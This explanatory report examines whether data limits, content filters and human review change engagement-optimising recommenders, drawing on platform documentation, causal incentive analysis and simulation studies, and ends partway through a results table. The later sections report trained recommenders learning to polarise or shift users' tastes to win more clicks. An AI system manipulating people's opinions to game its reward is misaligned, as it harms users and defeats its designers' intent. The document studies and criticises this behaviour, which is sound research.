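# Whether new data limits or human review change a recommender that keeps the same objective

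## What a recommender optimises and where it can be changed

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items such as posts, videos, songs, products, job openings or adverts for a particular person, usually without a typed query. Modern systems descend from the collaborative filtering of the 1990s, which looked for patterns across users ("people who liked this also liked that"). A recommender's objective is the quantity that its operator trains and tunes it to raise. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a synthesis whose writers include staff at Meta, Google and Spotify, reports that most recommenders optimise some form of engagement, meaning measured user activity such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. Platforms funded by advertising have a commercial reason to choose engagement. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper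 and colleagues, 2025) notes that more time on a platform brings in more advertising revenue and more data for targeting adverts, and that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage.

Critics and regulators blame this design for several harms, the most familiar being exposure to toxic or distressing content. In a 2018 company note that Moehring and colleagues quote, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that posts draw more engagement on average as they come closer to breaking the platform's rules, even when people later say they dislike the posts. He called this pattern natural, but Moehring and colleagues disagree because creators shape their posts to suit whatever the ranking rewards.

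Compulsive use is a different kind of harm, because each video in a four-hour session may be harmless. In February 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, preliminarily found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it, according to IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026).

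The evidence on polarization is weaker. Researchers often measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the opposing one. Stray and colleagues call the findings mixed. They note that American polarization began to rise decades before social media. Paying Americans to stay off social media for several weeks slightly reduced their polarization on issues, but an attempted replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina found an increase in a measure of ethnic polarization. Both experiments removed the whole platform, so neither isolates the effect of the ranking. Finally, discriminatory delivery occurs when a recommender distributes job openings or other adverts unevenly across legally protected groups.

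One remedy is to change what the recommender maximises. Others keep the same objective but withhold some of the data or have people check the results. How much these can achieve depends on where in the system each one acts.

### From a pool of billions to one feed

Large recommenders narrow down the available items in stages. Before any personalisation, moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate retrieval then makes a fast, rough selection. On Explore, the part of Instagram where people discover new posts, several retrieval sources each pick hundreds of items out of billions (Meta, 2023). One common method uses two neural networks. The first turns what the system knows about the user into a list of numbers, and the second does the same for each item. Training moves a user's numbers closer to those of the items the user engages with. When the user opens the app, the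 system fetches the items whose numbers are closest to the user's. Engagement therefore shapes the feed before ranking starts, because the system only scores posts that it has retrieved.

The recommender next predicts what the user would do with each candidate. Explore does this in two passes. A light model cuts thousands of candidates down to about a hundred, and a heavy model then estimates the probability of each action, such as a click or a like. Meta trains the light model to predict which items the heavy model would rank highest. Twitter reported in 2023 that it selected about 1,500 candidates from hundreds of millions of posts and passed them to a network with some 48 million parameters, which used thousands of features to produce ten probabilities for each post.

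PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that X, formerly Twitter, published the code of a newer system in January 2026. In the documentation of the May release, X (2026) describes a transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots. It uses the user's engagement history, such as past likes and replies, to estimate the probabilities of fifteen actions, including liking, replying, muting, blocking and reporting. The company says it has eliminated every hand-engineered feature.

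A ranking formula then turns the predictions into one number per item. It is a weighted sum, and the version that Meta gives for Explore comes to this:

Score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ − w₃p₃ + …

p₁ is the predicted probability that the user clicks on the post, p₂ that the user likes it, and p₃ that the user asks to see fewer posts like it, so the third term lowers the post's score. Meta's engineers set or tune the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. After scoring, further rules remove or demote posts that look harmful and break up runs of posts from one author, and the app displays what remains.

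Finally, the system records what the user did and learns from it. Meta can retrain the Explore models every hour. The system records reactions only to posts it displayed, and those reactions train the models that select the next posts. A change anywhere in the funnel therefore alters later training data as well as today's feed.

### Three things that people call the objective

Engineers, regulators and critics all speak of a recommender's objective, and they can mean at least three things.

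In machine learning, "objective" usually refers to a predictor's training loss, a number that measures how far its predictions were from what users did and that training reduces. A reply predictor with a low loss is accurate about which posts users will reply to. It does not by itself steer users towards posts that provoke replies, and it does not distinguish a grateful reply from an insult.

The weights in the ranking formula determine which predicted behaviours the recommender promotes. If replies carry a high weight, posts with a high predicted reply rate rank higher. Engineers can change the weights overnight without changing any predictor. A company could also keep the weight on replies but redefine which replies count. The predictor would then train on different labels, and the same weight would reward different behaviour.

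The company metric sits above both, and the company uses it to decide which changes to release. Meta describes this process for Explore, which has hundreds of tunable settings. Engineers choose which settings to vary, a goal metric to raise, and limits on how far certain other metrics may fall. An automated search then looks for the best values. The weights are therefore chosen to raise the goal metric, and they will change again whenever the search finds a combination that raises it further within those limits.

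TikTok is a good illustration of the gap between formula and metric. *The New York Times* obtained an internal document from the company in 2021, and *What Makes TikTok Tick*, a summary on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the primary goal in it as adding daily active users, which depends mainly on time spent and on people coming back. Gizmodo prints the formula from the same document, which the document itself describes as highly simplified:

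P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

The reporting does not define the terms, but P probably stands for a probability, E for an expected amount and V for the value that TikTok assigns. The sum does not include daily active users, though they are the reason TikTok uses it.

If a company replaces only its metric, today's feed stays the same and only later releases differ. More often, companies change the ranking formula and keep the metric. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) documents such a case in Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. The company asked randomly chosen viewers how well a video matched their interests, trained a model to predict the answers, and added that prediction to the ranking formula. The new formula modestly boosted videos with a high predicted match and demoted those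 with a low one. Meta reports that in a test on more than ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ones fell by 6.84 per cent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. Meta presents the survey as a way to look beyond likes and watch time, yet it counts the deployments as successes because they improved what it calls a "tier 0" metric for retention, the tendency of users to return.

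In related work at Meta, *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three survey questions that the platform could ask viewers straight after a video: whether the video was worth their time, whether it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The researchers favoured the third because its answers best predicted whether people came back the next day. They then used a model of those answers to adjust scores at the final ranking stage, and a 14-day experiment showed gains in retention, engagement and content quality. They therefore chose the question for how well it predicted usage, rather than for how well it measured stated preferences, meaning what users say they want or value as opposed to what they click.

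### Where one can intervene

An *input restriction* withholds data from the recommender, such as a user's personal history or demographic attributes like age and sex. The predictors receive less information, but they still forecast the same things, and the formula weighs those forecasts in the same way. How much personalisation a restriction removes depends on the system. In a design like X's, which learns relevance almost entirely from engagement history, withholding that history would remove most of the personalisation, whereas withholding age might change very little.

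A *content filter* is a rule that removes, adds or demotes items without changing the ranking formula. X's feed has several, including a step that lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author and a final check for spam, violence and gore. Whether something is a filter or part of the formula depends partly on how the system is implemented. A penalty for toxic posts can be a separate rule or a negative term in the formula's weighted sum, and both may produce the same order. Here, only rules outside the sum count as filters, and any term inside it is part of the formula.

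*Item review* means that people judge individual posts or videos and remove or demote them. It suits harms that are visible in a single item, such as a threat or a graphic video. It usually misses compulsive use, which can develop without any one video being objectionable, and discriminatory delivery, where the advert may be acceptable but the selection of who receives it is not.

In *launch review*, people decide whether to release a change to the recommender. Stray and colleagues describe the usual process from the experience of those among them who work on large platforms, noting that companies publish little about it. A team tests the change on stored data, then runs an A/B test, in which small groups of users get the new version and others keep the old one. If the change makes the news in the feed more politically diverse but lowers engagement, staff negotiate over whether the gain justifies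 the loss. If they release it, they may set numerical guardrails to prevent another team's later change from reversing the improvement unnoticed. Launch reviewers can see effects on whole populations, which item reviewers cannot, but only through the metrics the company has chosen to compute.

An *objective change* alters what the predictors forecast, the weights or terms of the ranking formula, or the company metric. Facebook's 2018 ranking change and the survey term in Reels are both examples, although the company metric did not change in the Reels case.

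### A small ranking example

The difference between an input restriction and an objective change shows up in a calculation with invented numbers. A platform ranks posts by

Score = P(like) + 10 × P(reply).

Post X is a provocative post that tends to draw replies, with a predicted like rate of 0.10 and a predicted reply rate of 0.05. Post Y is a pleasant picture that people like but rarely reply to, with predicted rates of 0.30 and 0.01.

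| What changes | Score of X | Score of Y | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.60 | 0.30 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.40 | X |
| A withheld input lowers X's predicted reply rate to 0.04 | 0.10 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.50 | 0.40 | X |
| A withheld input lowers X's predicted reply rate to 0.02 | 0.10 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.30 | 0.40 | Y |
| The reply weight falls from 10 to 2, with no data withheld | 0.10 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.20 | 0.30 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.32 | Y |

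The two posts tie when X's predicted reply rate is 0.03, so a data restriction changes their order only if it pushes the prediction below that level. That depends on how much the withheld input contributed and whether other data can replace it. A permitted input that carries much of the same information is called a proxy variable, and with a good proxy the prediction may rise back towards 0.05 after retraining. A restriction also doesn't lower predicted replies overall. An accurate model with less information makes forecasts closer to the average, so its predicted reply rate for X falls for the users most likely to reply and may rise for the others.

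Cutting the reply weight affects every post and every user at once. Any reply weight below 5 puts Y first, however good the predictions are. But the cut also demotes useful discussions, which earn replies too. A content filter that halves X's score would also put Y first (0.40 against 0.30), as would a reviewer who deletes X. However, the next provocative post with the same predicted rates will score 0.60 again unless the filter or the reviewer catches it.

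A weight of 10 is small compared with some used in practice. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* reports figures that Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found in a file accompanying Twitter's 2023 code. Taken at face value, they made a like worth half a retweet and a reply worth 27 retweets, or 54 likes. A reply that the original author answered was worth 75 retweets. X's 2026 documentation gives the form of the sum but not the weights.

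### Watch time as a feature and as a target

Some kinds of data are hard to classify because they can be both an input to a predictor and the target it predicts. Moehring and colleagues list watch time among the signals used in ranking and also among the behaviours that models predict. The input, or feature, is how long the user watched earlier videos, while the target is how long the model expects the user to watch the next one. The ranking formula then rewards that expected time, as the playtime term in TikTok's formula does.

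"Stop using watch time" can therefore mean restricting an input or changing the objective. A platform restricts an input if it deletes past watch time from the features but keeps the playtime term. This restriction may be weak, because the recommender will still favour the videos it expects to hold people longest, estimating this from likes, topics and other data. The platform must also keep recording watch time, since the predictor needs true durations to train on. A platform changes the objective if it sets the value of playtime to zero, even if it keeps the viewing record as an input. Past viewing can then still help to predict likes, but a long expected view no longer earns a video any points. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful 'rabbit hole' recommendations* reports that later in 2026 the European Commission proposed "disabling viewing time as an indicator for recommending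 content", which could mean either change.

A platform could limit the data its recommender uses, add human review, and still select for long sessions. If time spent remains the company metric, engineers will tend to release whichever new combination of likes, comments and shares keeps people watching.

### The question

Strictly, "the same objective" means that the prediction targets, the ranking formula and the company metric all stay as they are. A platform can still withhold data, add filters, or employ people to judge items and launches. The question is whether these measures reduce compulsive use, polarization, discriminatory delivery and exposure to toxic or distressing content, by how much, and whether any reduction lasts after the next retraining. Launch review has a further difficulty because the people who could stop a harmful change may themselves be accountable for the engagement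 figures it improves.

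## What formal models predict when inputs are withheld

In the ranking example above, withholding an input reordered two posts only when it changed a prediction enough. With causal influence diagrams, we can draw some conclusions about such cases without knowing the numbers. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to represent a decision problem as a network of variables, with arrows running from causes to effects. A decision node is what the system chooses, such as which post to show. A utility node is what it maximises, such as clicks. Everything else, such as the user's opinions, is a structure node. An arrow into the decision node is called an information link because it marks something the system can observe when it chooses. Restricting an input deletes an information link, while changing the objective alters the utility node or the arrows into it.

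A policy is a rule that turns observations into decisions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected utility. The results below concern optimal policies, so they don't establish what any particular trained recommender does. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), a preprint that fed into the 2021 paper, assumes only that the system is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goal.

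### When removing an input works

Everitt and colleagues begin with a university that predicts applicants' grades to decide whom to admit. The predictor observes each applicant's gender and high school, but not race. In this hypothetical cohort, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of the education, and education affects the university grade. Gender has no effect on grades. The utility is the prediction's accuracy.

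An observation is *material* if losing it would lower the best score that any policy can reach. Write V\*(M) for the highest expected utility attainable in a model M. The observation X is material if

V\*(M without the link from X to the decision) < V\*(M).

The diagram alone can often show that an observation is useless. This is the case if the observation carries no further information about the utility once we take the decision and all the other observations as given. The formal test, d-separation, checks whether every path between the observation and the utility is blocked. An observed variable blocks a path if it sits in the middle of a chain or is a common cause of its two neighbours. A variable where two arrows meet also blocks a path, unless the system observes it or one of its effects. Gender is useless here because its only path to accuracy runs through the prediction, which we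 take as given. High school passes the test for usefulness because it is connected to accuracy through education and the grade.

A variable X has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that setting X to another value, with all the background randomness unchanged, would sometimes change the decision. The system need not observe X. The test is whether a directed path still leads from X to the decision after the information links from useless observations are deleted. For example, race has a response incentive because a path runs from it through high school to the decision, but gender does not, because the test deletes its link as a useless observation.

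A decision violates counterfactual fairness if it would have been different had the applicant's race been different. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies violate this standard exactly when race has a response incentive. A predictor could still discriminate by gender, but doing so would not make it more accurate.

Withholding race would have no effect, because the predictor never had it. Removing high school eliminates the response incentive by cutting the only remaining path from race to the prediction. It also loses some accuracy, since high school provided information about grades that gender could not.

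High school is a proxy for race in this example, which shows why proxies are easy to miss. While high school is an input, adding race would not improve the predictor's accuracy. An auditor who tested only for such an improvement would find no problem, even though every optimal policy depends on race. If high school is removed, the predictions no longer depend on race, but adding race would now improve accuracy, and an optimal predictor would use it if it became available.

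Everitt and colleagues warn that withheld information can become available by accident, through unexpected correlations between a sensitive attribute and the permitted inputs. Suppose that race also affects where applicants live, and the university adds postcodes to the data. Postcode then carries information about race, and so about the school and the grade, which restores the response incentive on race. An advertising system that no longer receives users' age or sex could have the same problem if it still receives their browsing history.

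An input restriction can completely remove a recommender's dependence on a sensitive attribute without changing its objective, provided that the restriction covers every useful proxy. That is hard to guarantee when the system has thousands of features or learns its own from a long engagement history. Everitt and colleagues also note that their diagram-based method cannot compare the strength of incentives, so it cannot distinguish a proxy that barely matters from one that restores nearly all of the missing information.

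### Influence over the user

The second example in *Agent Incentives* is a recommender that chooses posts to maximise a user's clicks. It observes a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect clicks both directly and through their influence on the user's later opinions. The designers want the system to choose posts that suit the user's interests, without using polarising posts to make the user's clicks more predictable.

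Here the worry is what the system changes, so the relevant concept is the *instrumental control incentive*. A variable has one if influencing it is a way for the system to score higher. The definition uses a thought experiment. Suppose the recommender shows its usual post, but the user's opinion shifts as if the user had seen another post, d. Write U for the clicks in the ordinary case and U(O_d) for the clicks in this hypothetical one. Opinion has an instrumental control incentive if, given what the recommender observes and for every optimal policy,

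E[U(O_d)] ≠ E[U].

This isolates the part of a post's effect on clicks that passes through opinion. The variable must be both worth controlling and possible to control. Carey and colleagues illustrate the second condition with a chess program that would benefit if its opponent resigned at once but has no move that makes this happen. Likewise, the recommender might score higher if the user had arrived with different opinions, but no post can change the opinions the user arrived with.

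The diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to the utility. In the recommender, this path runs from posts through influenced opinion to clicks.

This path cannot contain an information link, because information links point into the decision, the path starts there, and the diagram allows no loops. Deleting every input, including the user model and the click history, would therefore leave the path intact. This is the main formal reason to doubt that data limits alone can stop a recommender from influencing people to get clicks.

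The criterion shows that the incentive is possible, meaning that it arises for some set of numbers consistent with the diagram. It may be absent with other numbers, and withholding data can change whether it is present, so the criterion doesn't prove that data limits have no effect on the incentive.

### A two-round example

In an invented example, a recommender shows a user one post today and a follow-up tomorrow, and scores each possible first post by the expected number of clicks over both days. A neutral post has a 0.30 chance of a click, and so does its follow-up, so it scores 0.60. A polarising post has a 0.28 chance of a click, but it leaves the user more excitable, which raises the follow-up's chance to 0.50 and gives a score of 0.78.

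If polarising posts raise every user's later clicks, a recommender that has learned this from people in general will choose them whether or not it has the user's history, age and politics.

Now suppose that the post works only if it matches the user's political leaning. The platform has a left-wing and a right-wing version, and half its users lean each way. The follow-up has a 0.50 chance of a click after a match and 0.10 after a mismatch. A recommender that observes the leaning always picks the right version and again scores 0.78. One that does not observe it picks correctly half the time, so the follow-up's average chance of a click is 0.30, no higher than after a neutral post. Its total is 0.58, less than the 0.60 from showing the neutral post.

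| Case | Polarising post | Neutral post | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on everyone, with or without personal data | 0.28 + 0.50 = 0.78 | 0.60 | Polarising |
| Must match the leaning, which is visible | 0.28 + 0.50 = 0.78 | 0.60 | Polarising |
| Must match the leaning, which is hidden | 0.28 + ½(0.50 + 0.10) = 0.58 | 0.60 | Neutral |
| Leaning hidden, but a proxy guesses it correctly 60 per cent of the time | 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.62 | 0.60 | Polarising |
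| Leaning visible, but both days scored by the user's original opinions | 0.28 + 0.28 = 0.56 | 0.60 | Neutral |

The restriction works in the third row, even with the same objective, because this kind of influence depends on tailoring. But the margin is thin, since the polarising post wins again once a permitted input identifies the leaning more than 55 per cent of the time.

The recommender favours the polarising post only if its objective also includes tomorrow's clicks. A formula that predicted only the next click would choose the neutral post, 0.30 against 0.28, with or without the data. Most ranking terms predict only the immediate response, but companies tune the weights partly for retention. A set of weights that happens to favour the polarising post could therefore win a retention test even if no model in the system had predicted the change in opinion. Experiments are needed to show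 whether training or tuning finds such strategies in practice, and simulations have tested this with trained agents.

### Rewarding predicted clicks

The last row of the table shows the redesign that Everitt and colleagues propose. The designers score the recommender by the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts, rather than by the clicks it receives. The model must reflect the user's preferences before the recommender influenced them. This removes the arrow from influenced opinion to the utility in the diagram, and with it the path that allowed an incentive to influence opinion. The recommender keeps an instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks, so it is still optimized to choose posts the user would like.

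In the example, tomorrow's follow-up scores the 0.28 that the original user would have given it, however their opinions have changed since, so changing those opinions adds nothing to the score. This holds even when the recommender observes the user's leaning perfectly, so this way of scoring avoids the search for proxies.

Withholding inputs does not stop opinions from changing. An instrumental control incentive covers influence that raises the score, and Everitt and colleagues say explicitly that it excludes side effects. Suppose the neutral post had only a 0.27 chance of a click each day. It would score 0.54 against the polarising post's 0.56. The recommender would choose the polarising post because the original user finds it slightly more attractive, and the user would still become polarised.

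A more serious objection concerns where the model of the user comes from. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which Everitt also co-wrote, examines the redesign with a more detailed type of diagram. For each variable, the diagram adds a second node, called a mechanism, that determines how the variable depends on its causes. The diagram can then show whether the recommender's policy would change if people reacted to posts differently. If it would, the paper counts the influence as goal-directed.

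The effect of withholding inputs depends on the training data. Companies commonly train click models on past clicks, including clicks by people whose opinions earlier recommendations had already changed. If people were easier to polarise, the data would contain more clicks on polarising follow-ups, the model would predict more such clicks, and the recommender would select more polarising posts. Posts' influence on opinion therefore still affects the objective through the training data, although the original diagram contains no path for it.

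In the two-round example, suppose that half of the people in the click records had seen the first polarising post before the follow-up. The model then predicts a click rate of 0.39 for the follow-up, halfway between 0.28 and 0.50. The polarising pair scores 0.67, which is higher than the neutral pair. It would score higher whenever more than about 18 per cent of those people had seen the first post.

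Everitt and colleagues anticipated part of this. They say that the prediction must not include the effect of earlier posts, and suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the platform offered it on its own. Kenton and colleagues accept that Everitt and colleagues probably had such a procedure in mind, but object that the same diagram fits both the safe procedure and the unsafe one. They conclude that one can trust this kind of analysis only if no mechanism except the system's own decision rule depends on another mechanism.

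They add that this assumption is often reasonable. It looks doubtful for a commercial recommender, whose models are retrained on reactions to posts that earlier models selected. Clean data would have to come from people the system had not yet influenced, and a platform with long-standing users has few of those. The redesign is therefore sound in principle, but a company that only replaced clicks with clicks predicted from its own logs might change very little.

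### Filters, and tastes that shift

A content filter is a constraint, so the recommender picks the highest-scoring post that passes it. In the two-round example, if the filter blocks the polarising post, the recommender picks the neutral one. But if a milder polarising post with click rates of 0.29 and then 0.40 passes the filter, the recommender picks that instead, because its total of 0.69 is the highest score. The filter reduces the damage the recommender can do but leaves the reward for doing it unchanged.

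*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2024) models a platform with a perfect filter, so it never recommends a harmful item. Users either click on a recommendation or find something for themselves, which may be harmful material from elsewhere on the internet. The recommender can affect this indirect harm only through which harmless items it recommends.

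Suppose first that users' tastes are fixed. Let c be the probability that the user clicks on a recommendation and h the probability that an item they find for themselves is harmful. The probability of harm is then (1 − c)h. If the platform gives harm a weight of λ in the objective, its score is

c − λ(1 − c)h = (1 + λh)c − λh.

With fixed tastes, h is a constant, so the score rises with c whatever the value of λ. The best policy is to recommend the items that the user is most likely to click, as before. Chee and colleagues prove this under general conditions. The platform can add a harm penalty of any size and the feed will stay the same, which is surprising if one expects an objective change to be the stronger remedy. In this model, more clicks mean less harm, because a user occupied with permitted items is not looking for harmful ones.

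The result no longer holds when consumption changes tastes. Chee and colleagues represent each user and each item as a list of numbers, and a user's taste for an item depends on how well the two lists match. Each time the user consumes an item, their list moves a little towards that item's list, while another force pulls it back towards their original tastes. Watching a permitted film that resembles harmful ones can therefore increase the user's taste for harmful films. This makes h depend on the recommendations, and the most clickable item may no longer be the safest.

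Chee and colleagues prove that repeatedly updating a recommender with fresh data can fall short of the best policy by an arbitrarily large amount. In the method they analyse, which resembles ordinary retraining, the platform measures the user's current tastes, finds the best recommendations for those tastes, waits for the tastes to settle, and repeats. Because the platform treats current tastes as fixed at every step, it always maximises clicks, and the harm penalty never affects its recommendations. Clicks and harm are both probabilities, so very large shortfalls require a very large λ. The theorem is therefore more useful for understanding why the method fails than for estimating how badly a real platform would do.

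Their experiment gives a better idea of the size of the effect. For each of five genres, they used MovieLens film ratings for 100 films and 100 users. They counted a film as harmful if the IMDb parental guide rated it "severe" in any category, such as violence or profanity. They then calculated where each user's tastes would settle under different policies, with one film recommended at a time and λ set to 100. The table gives the average probability that a user chose a harmful film once tastes had settled.

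| Genre | Clicks maximised for original tastes | Clicks maximised, with tastes re-estimated | Harm and shifting tastes both taken into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 7.1% | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| Adventure | 4.8% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| Comedy | 6.2% | 5.4% | 4.5% |
| Fantasy | 4.0% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Sci-fi | 5.4% | 5.5% | 3.7% |

Fresh data alone was enough in fantasy but did not help in sci-fi. The policy in the last column cut harm by 15 to 31 per cent relative to the first column and had a higher click rate in every genre. However, only the starting tastes come from real ratings. How tastes shift and users' freedom to pick from the whole catalogue are assumptions of the model. The experiment shows that a perfect filter can leave avoidable harm, but it cannot measure how much a real platform leaves.

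This remedy also conflicts somewhat with the predicted-clicks redesign. Everitt and colleagues want the recommender to gain nothing from changes in the user. Chee and colleagues want it to anticipate those changes and steer tastes away from harmful content, which is still influence, though towards an end the designers approve of. Planning around users' changing tastes would be dangerous in a system that maximised clicks alone, so the case for giving a recommender this ability depends on first having a trusted objective.

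### Objectives made from behaviour

Even a platform with good intentions would find it difficult to identify such an objective. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) assumes a platform that cares only about its users' welfare but can observe only their behaviour. It compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

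In their model each user has two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive, and with probability p an item hooks it, so that the user moves on to the next item without thinking. System 2 is the considered self, whose judgement the model treats as the user's real preference. After each item it remains interested with probability q. While it is interested, an item gives it an average value of v, at the cost of W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Once system 2 has had enough, it still cannot leave until an item fails to hook system 1. If the user visits at all, this gives

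expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each line covers the part of the session the user values, and the second covers the part when they are stuck. More impulsive content lengthens the session and lowers the benefit.

With W = 1, v = 1.5, q = 0.9 and p = 0, the average session is 10 items long and the user gains 5. If the platform makes the content harder to put down, raising p to 0.8, the session grows to 14 items and the gain falls to 1. If it instead holds the user's genuine interest for longer, raising q to about 0.93, the session also grows to 14 items, but the gain rises to 7. The two changes would look equally good in an A/B test that measured only session length.

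If the platform continues to raise p, sessions lengthen until they reach 15 items at p = 5/6, where the user's gain is zero. Beyond that point the user stays away. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform lengthens sessions this way, the content that maximises session length always leaves the user with no net benefit. Companies use retention metrics to look beyond clicks, but in the model retention falls only when a visit becomes worse than no visit. Tracking retention would therefore rule out the worst outcomes but could permit nearly all of the decline in the user's gain from 5 to 0.

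These mistakes do not require personal data or a greedy company. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in that reordered the feed on the user's behalf would make them too if it learned only from the user's activity. Engagement is not always misleading in their model, because benefit and session length can rise together for a while before diverging if the content that hooks people is also more valuable to them. Distinguishing these cases requires some information beyond session length, and they suggest that even a small amount could help. They also simplify the model by assuming that every item comes from the same distribution and that past sessions do not change the user.

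Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, find a gap between engagement and benefit even when users have no inner conflict. In their model, a platform shows two items at a time, and the user picks the one they value more, or neither. Popular items appeal moderately to everyone. Niche items disappoint most people, but a small fraction p of users value them very highly, at (1 − p)/p. Each choice adds one to engagement, however much the user enjoys the item, so when p is small enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows a niche item.

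The alternative policy starts by showing everyone one popular and one niche item. It uses each user's choices to update its estimate of the probability that they are a fan, and it does not switch to popular items until that estimate falls below its starting value, p. The loss of engagement depends on how much weight the platform gives to later rounds. If only the current round counts, engagement falls by 10.6 per cent and average benefit rises by 29.3 per cent. If each round counts 99 per cent as much as the one before, engagement falls by 0.12 per cent and average benefit rises by 53.4 per cent.

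These averages come from the limiting case in which fans are vanishingly rare and value niche items without bound, so almost all of the gain goes to very few people. Everyone else is slightly worse off until the platform stops testing them. In simulations with less extreme assumptions, Besbes and colleagues found that the two goals still conflicted when strong enthusiasm for niche items was rare enough, but not in every case.

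The policy doesn't measure benefit, but it needs each user's record of choices to identify the fans. Without this record, the platform could still show everyone the mixed pair in every round. By the same formulas, average benefit would be 29.3 per cent higher than with popular items alone, but the platform would permanently lose 10.6 per cent of its engagement instead of a fraction of one per cent. A company that ranks for engagement would probably reject that loss and show popular items to everyone. In this model, if personal history is withheld and the objective stays the same, the platform can no longer serve the users that the objective neglects with so little loss of engagement.

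## Simulations and training experiments

Simulations can test whether trained recommenders learn the strategies that the formal models predict. Researchers write a rule for how simulated users' tastes respond to what they see, train a recommender on those users, and track its choices and their tastes. The size of any effect depends on the rule, so these studies are better evidence about which strategies recommenders learn than about how much real people's tastes change.

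### Polarising users to win later clicks

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) define user tampering as changing people's opinions through recommendations as part of a policy for maximising long-term engagement. Their simulation uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over time.

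The recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time. For each post it picks a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and it earns a point if the user clicks. A strongly left-wing user begins with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance for each of the other two types. The other four users are a moderate left-winger, a centrist, and right-wing mirror images of the two left-wingers. When a left- or right-wing user sees a post from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on their own side's posts tends to rise, up to a maximum of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on research in which exposure to opposing views made people more polarised.

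Tampering can increase the total number of clicks. Suppose that each right-wing post raises a strongly left-wing user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post by 10 per cent, an invented figure. Showing this user 30 left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. Showing seven right-wing posts and then 23 left-wing ones would get about 18, because the first seven raise that chance to its maximum.

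The trained recommender learned a strategy of this kind. It showed left-wing users mostly left-wing and centrist posts in the first quarter of the session, which revealed their leaning. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, although they clicked on few of them, and in the second half it returned to left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed the centrist user, whose tastes could not shift under the rule, what that user already liked. The same phases appeared with four users who were not in the training.

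Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the trained recommender with a simple policy that picks sources at random for the first third of the session and then sticks to whichever has the best click rate. The simple policy earned a similar number of clicks, so tampering gained the recommender few extra clicks, yet repeated training runs kept producing it. A modest penalty on the recommender for polarising users might have changed the result, but the study did not include one.

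A ban on stored profiles would not have affected the study's recommender, because its only inputs were six counts from the current session: how many posts from each source it had shown and how many of those the user had clicked. It had no data on age, stated politics or earlier history, yet it identified a user's leaning within about eight posts. Without the six counts, it could not have determined which posts to show to whom. Kasirzadeh and Evans reject removing such data because reinforcement learning cannot work without a record of which recommendations succeeded. That is a good reason for a company that wants to keep this kind of system, but a regulator could reasonably ask it to use a different kind.

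The simulation is limited evidence because the researchers built in the rule that opposing posts polarise users. They also used a basic algorithm, Q-learning, because it provably converges on the best policy in a problem of this size. Large platforms would need a version with neural networks, which has no such guarantee and might settle on a safer policy.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also raise a new objection to Everitt and colleagues' proposed redesign, which scores posts by the clicks that the user's original self would have given. Someone who becomes interested in politics for their own reasons would keep getting a feed made for their old interests. A better objective would need to distinguish changes in interests that the recommender caused from those that would have happened anyway.

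### Penalising changes in taste

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to build such an objective. In their simulation, each user's taste is a point on a circle, and all users start close together. Users choose more predictably in some regions, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving their tastes there. Tastes move because users gradually adopt preferences that suit what they expect the feed to offer.

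The researchers trained four recommenders with the same inputs, which were the items shown so far and the user's choices. Two maximised immediate engagement and two maximised long-term engagement. One of each pair had a modified objective, the sum of three quantities:

engagement under current tastes + engagement under initial tastes + engagement under "natural" tastes.

The last two terms measure how much the items the user chose would have been worth to the same user with different tastes. One uses the tastes the user arrived with, and the other uses "natural" tastes, which are those the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random, a rough substitute for having no recommender. If a recommender leads someone to like items they would otherwise have disliked, the first term rises but the other two fall.

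| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by "natural" tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
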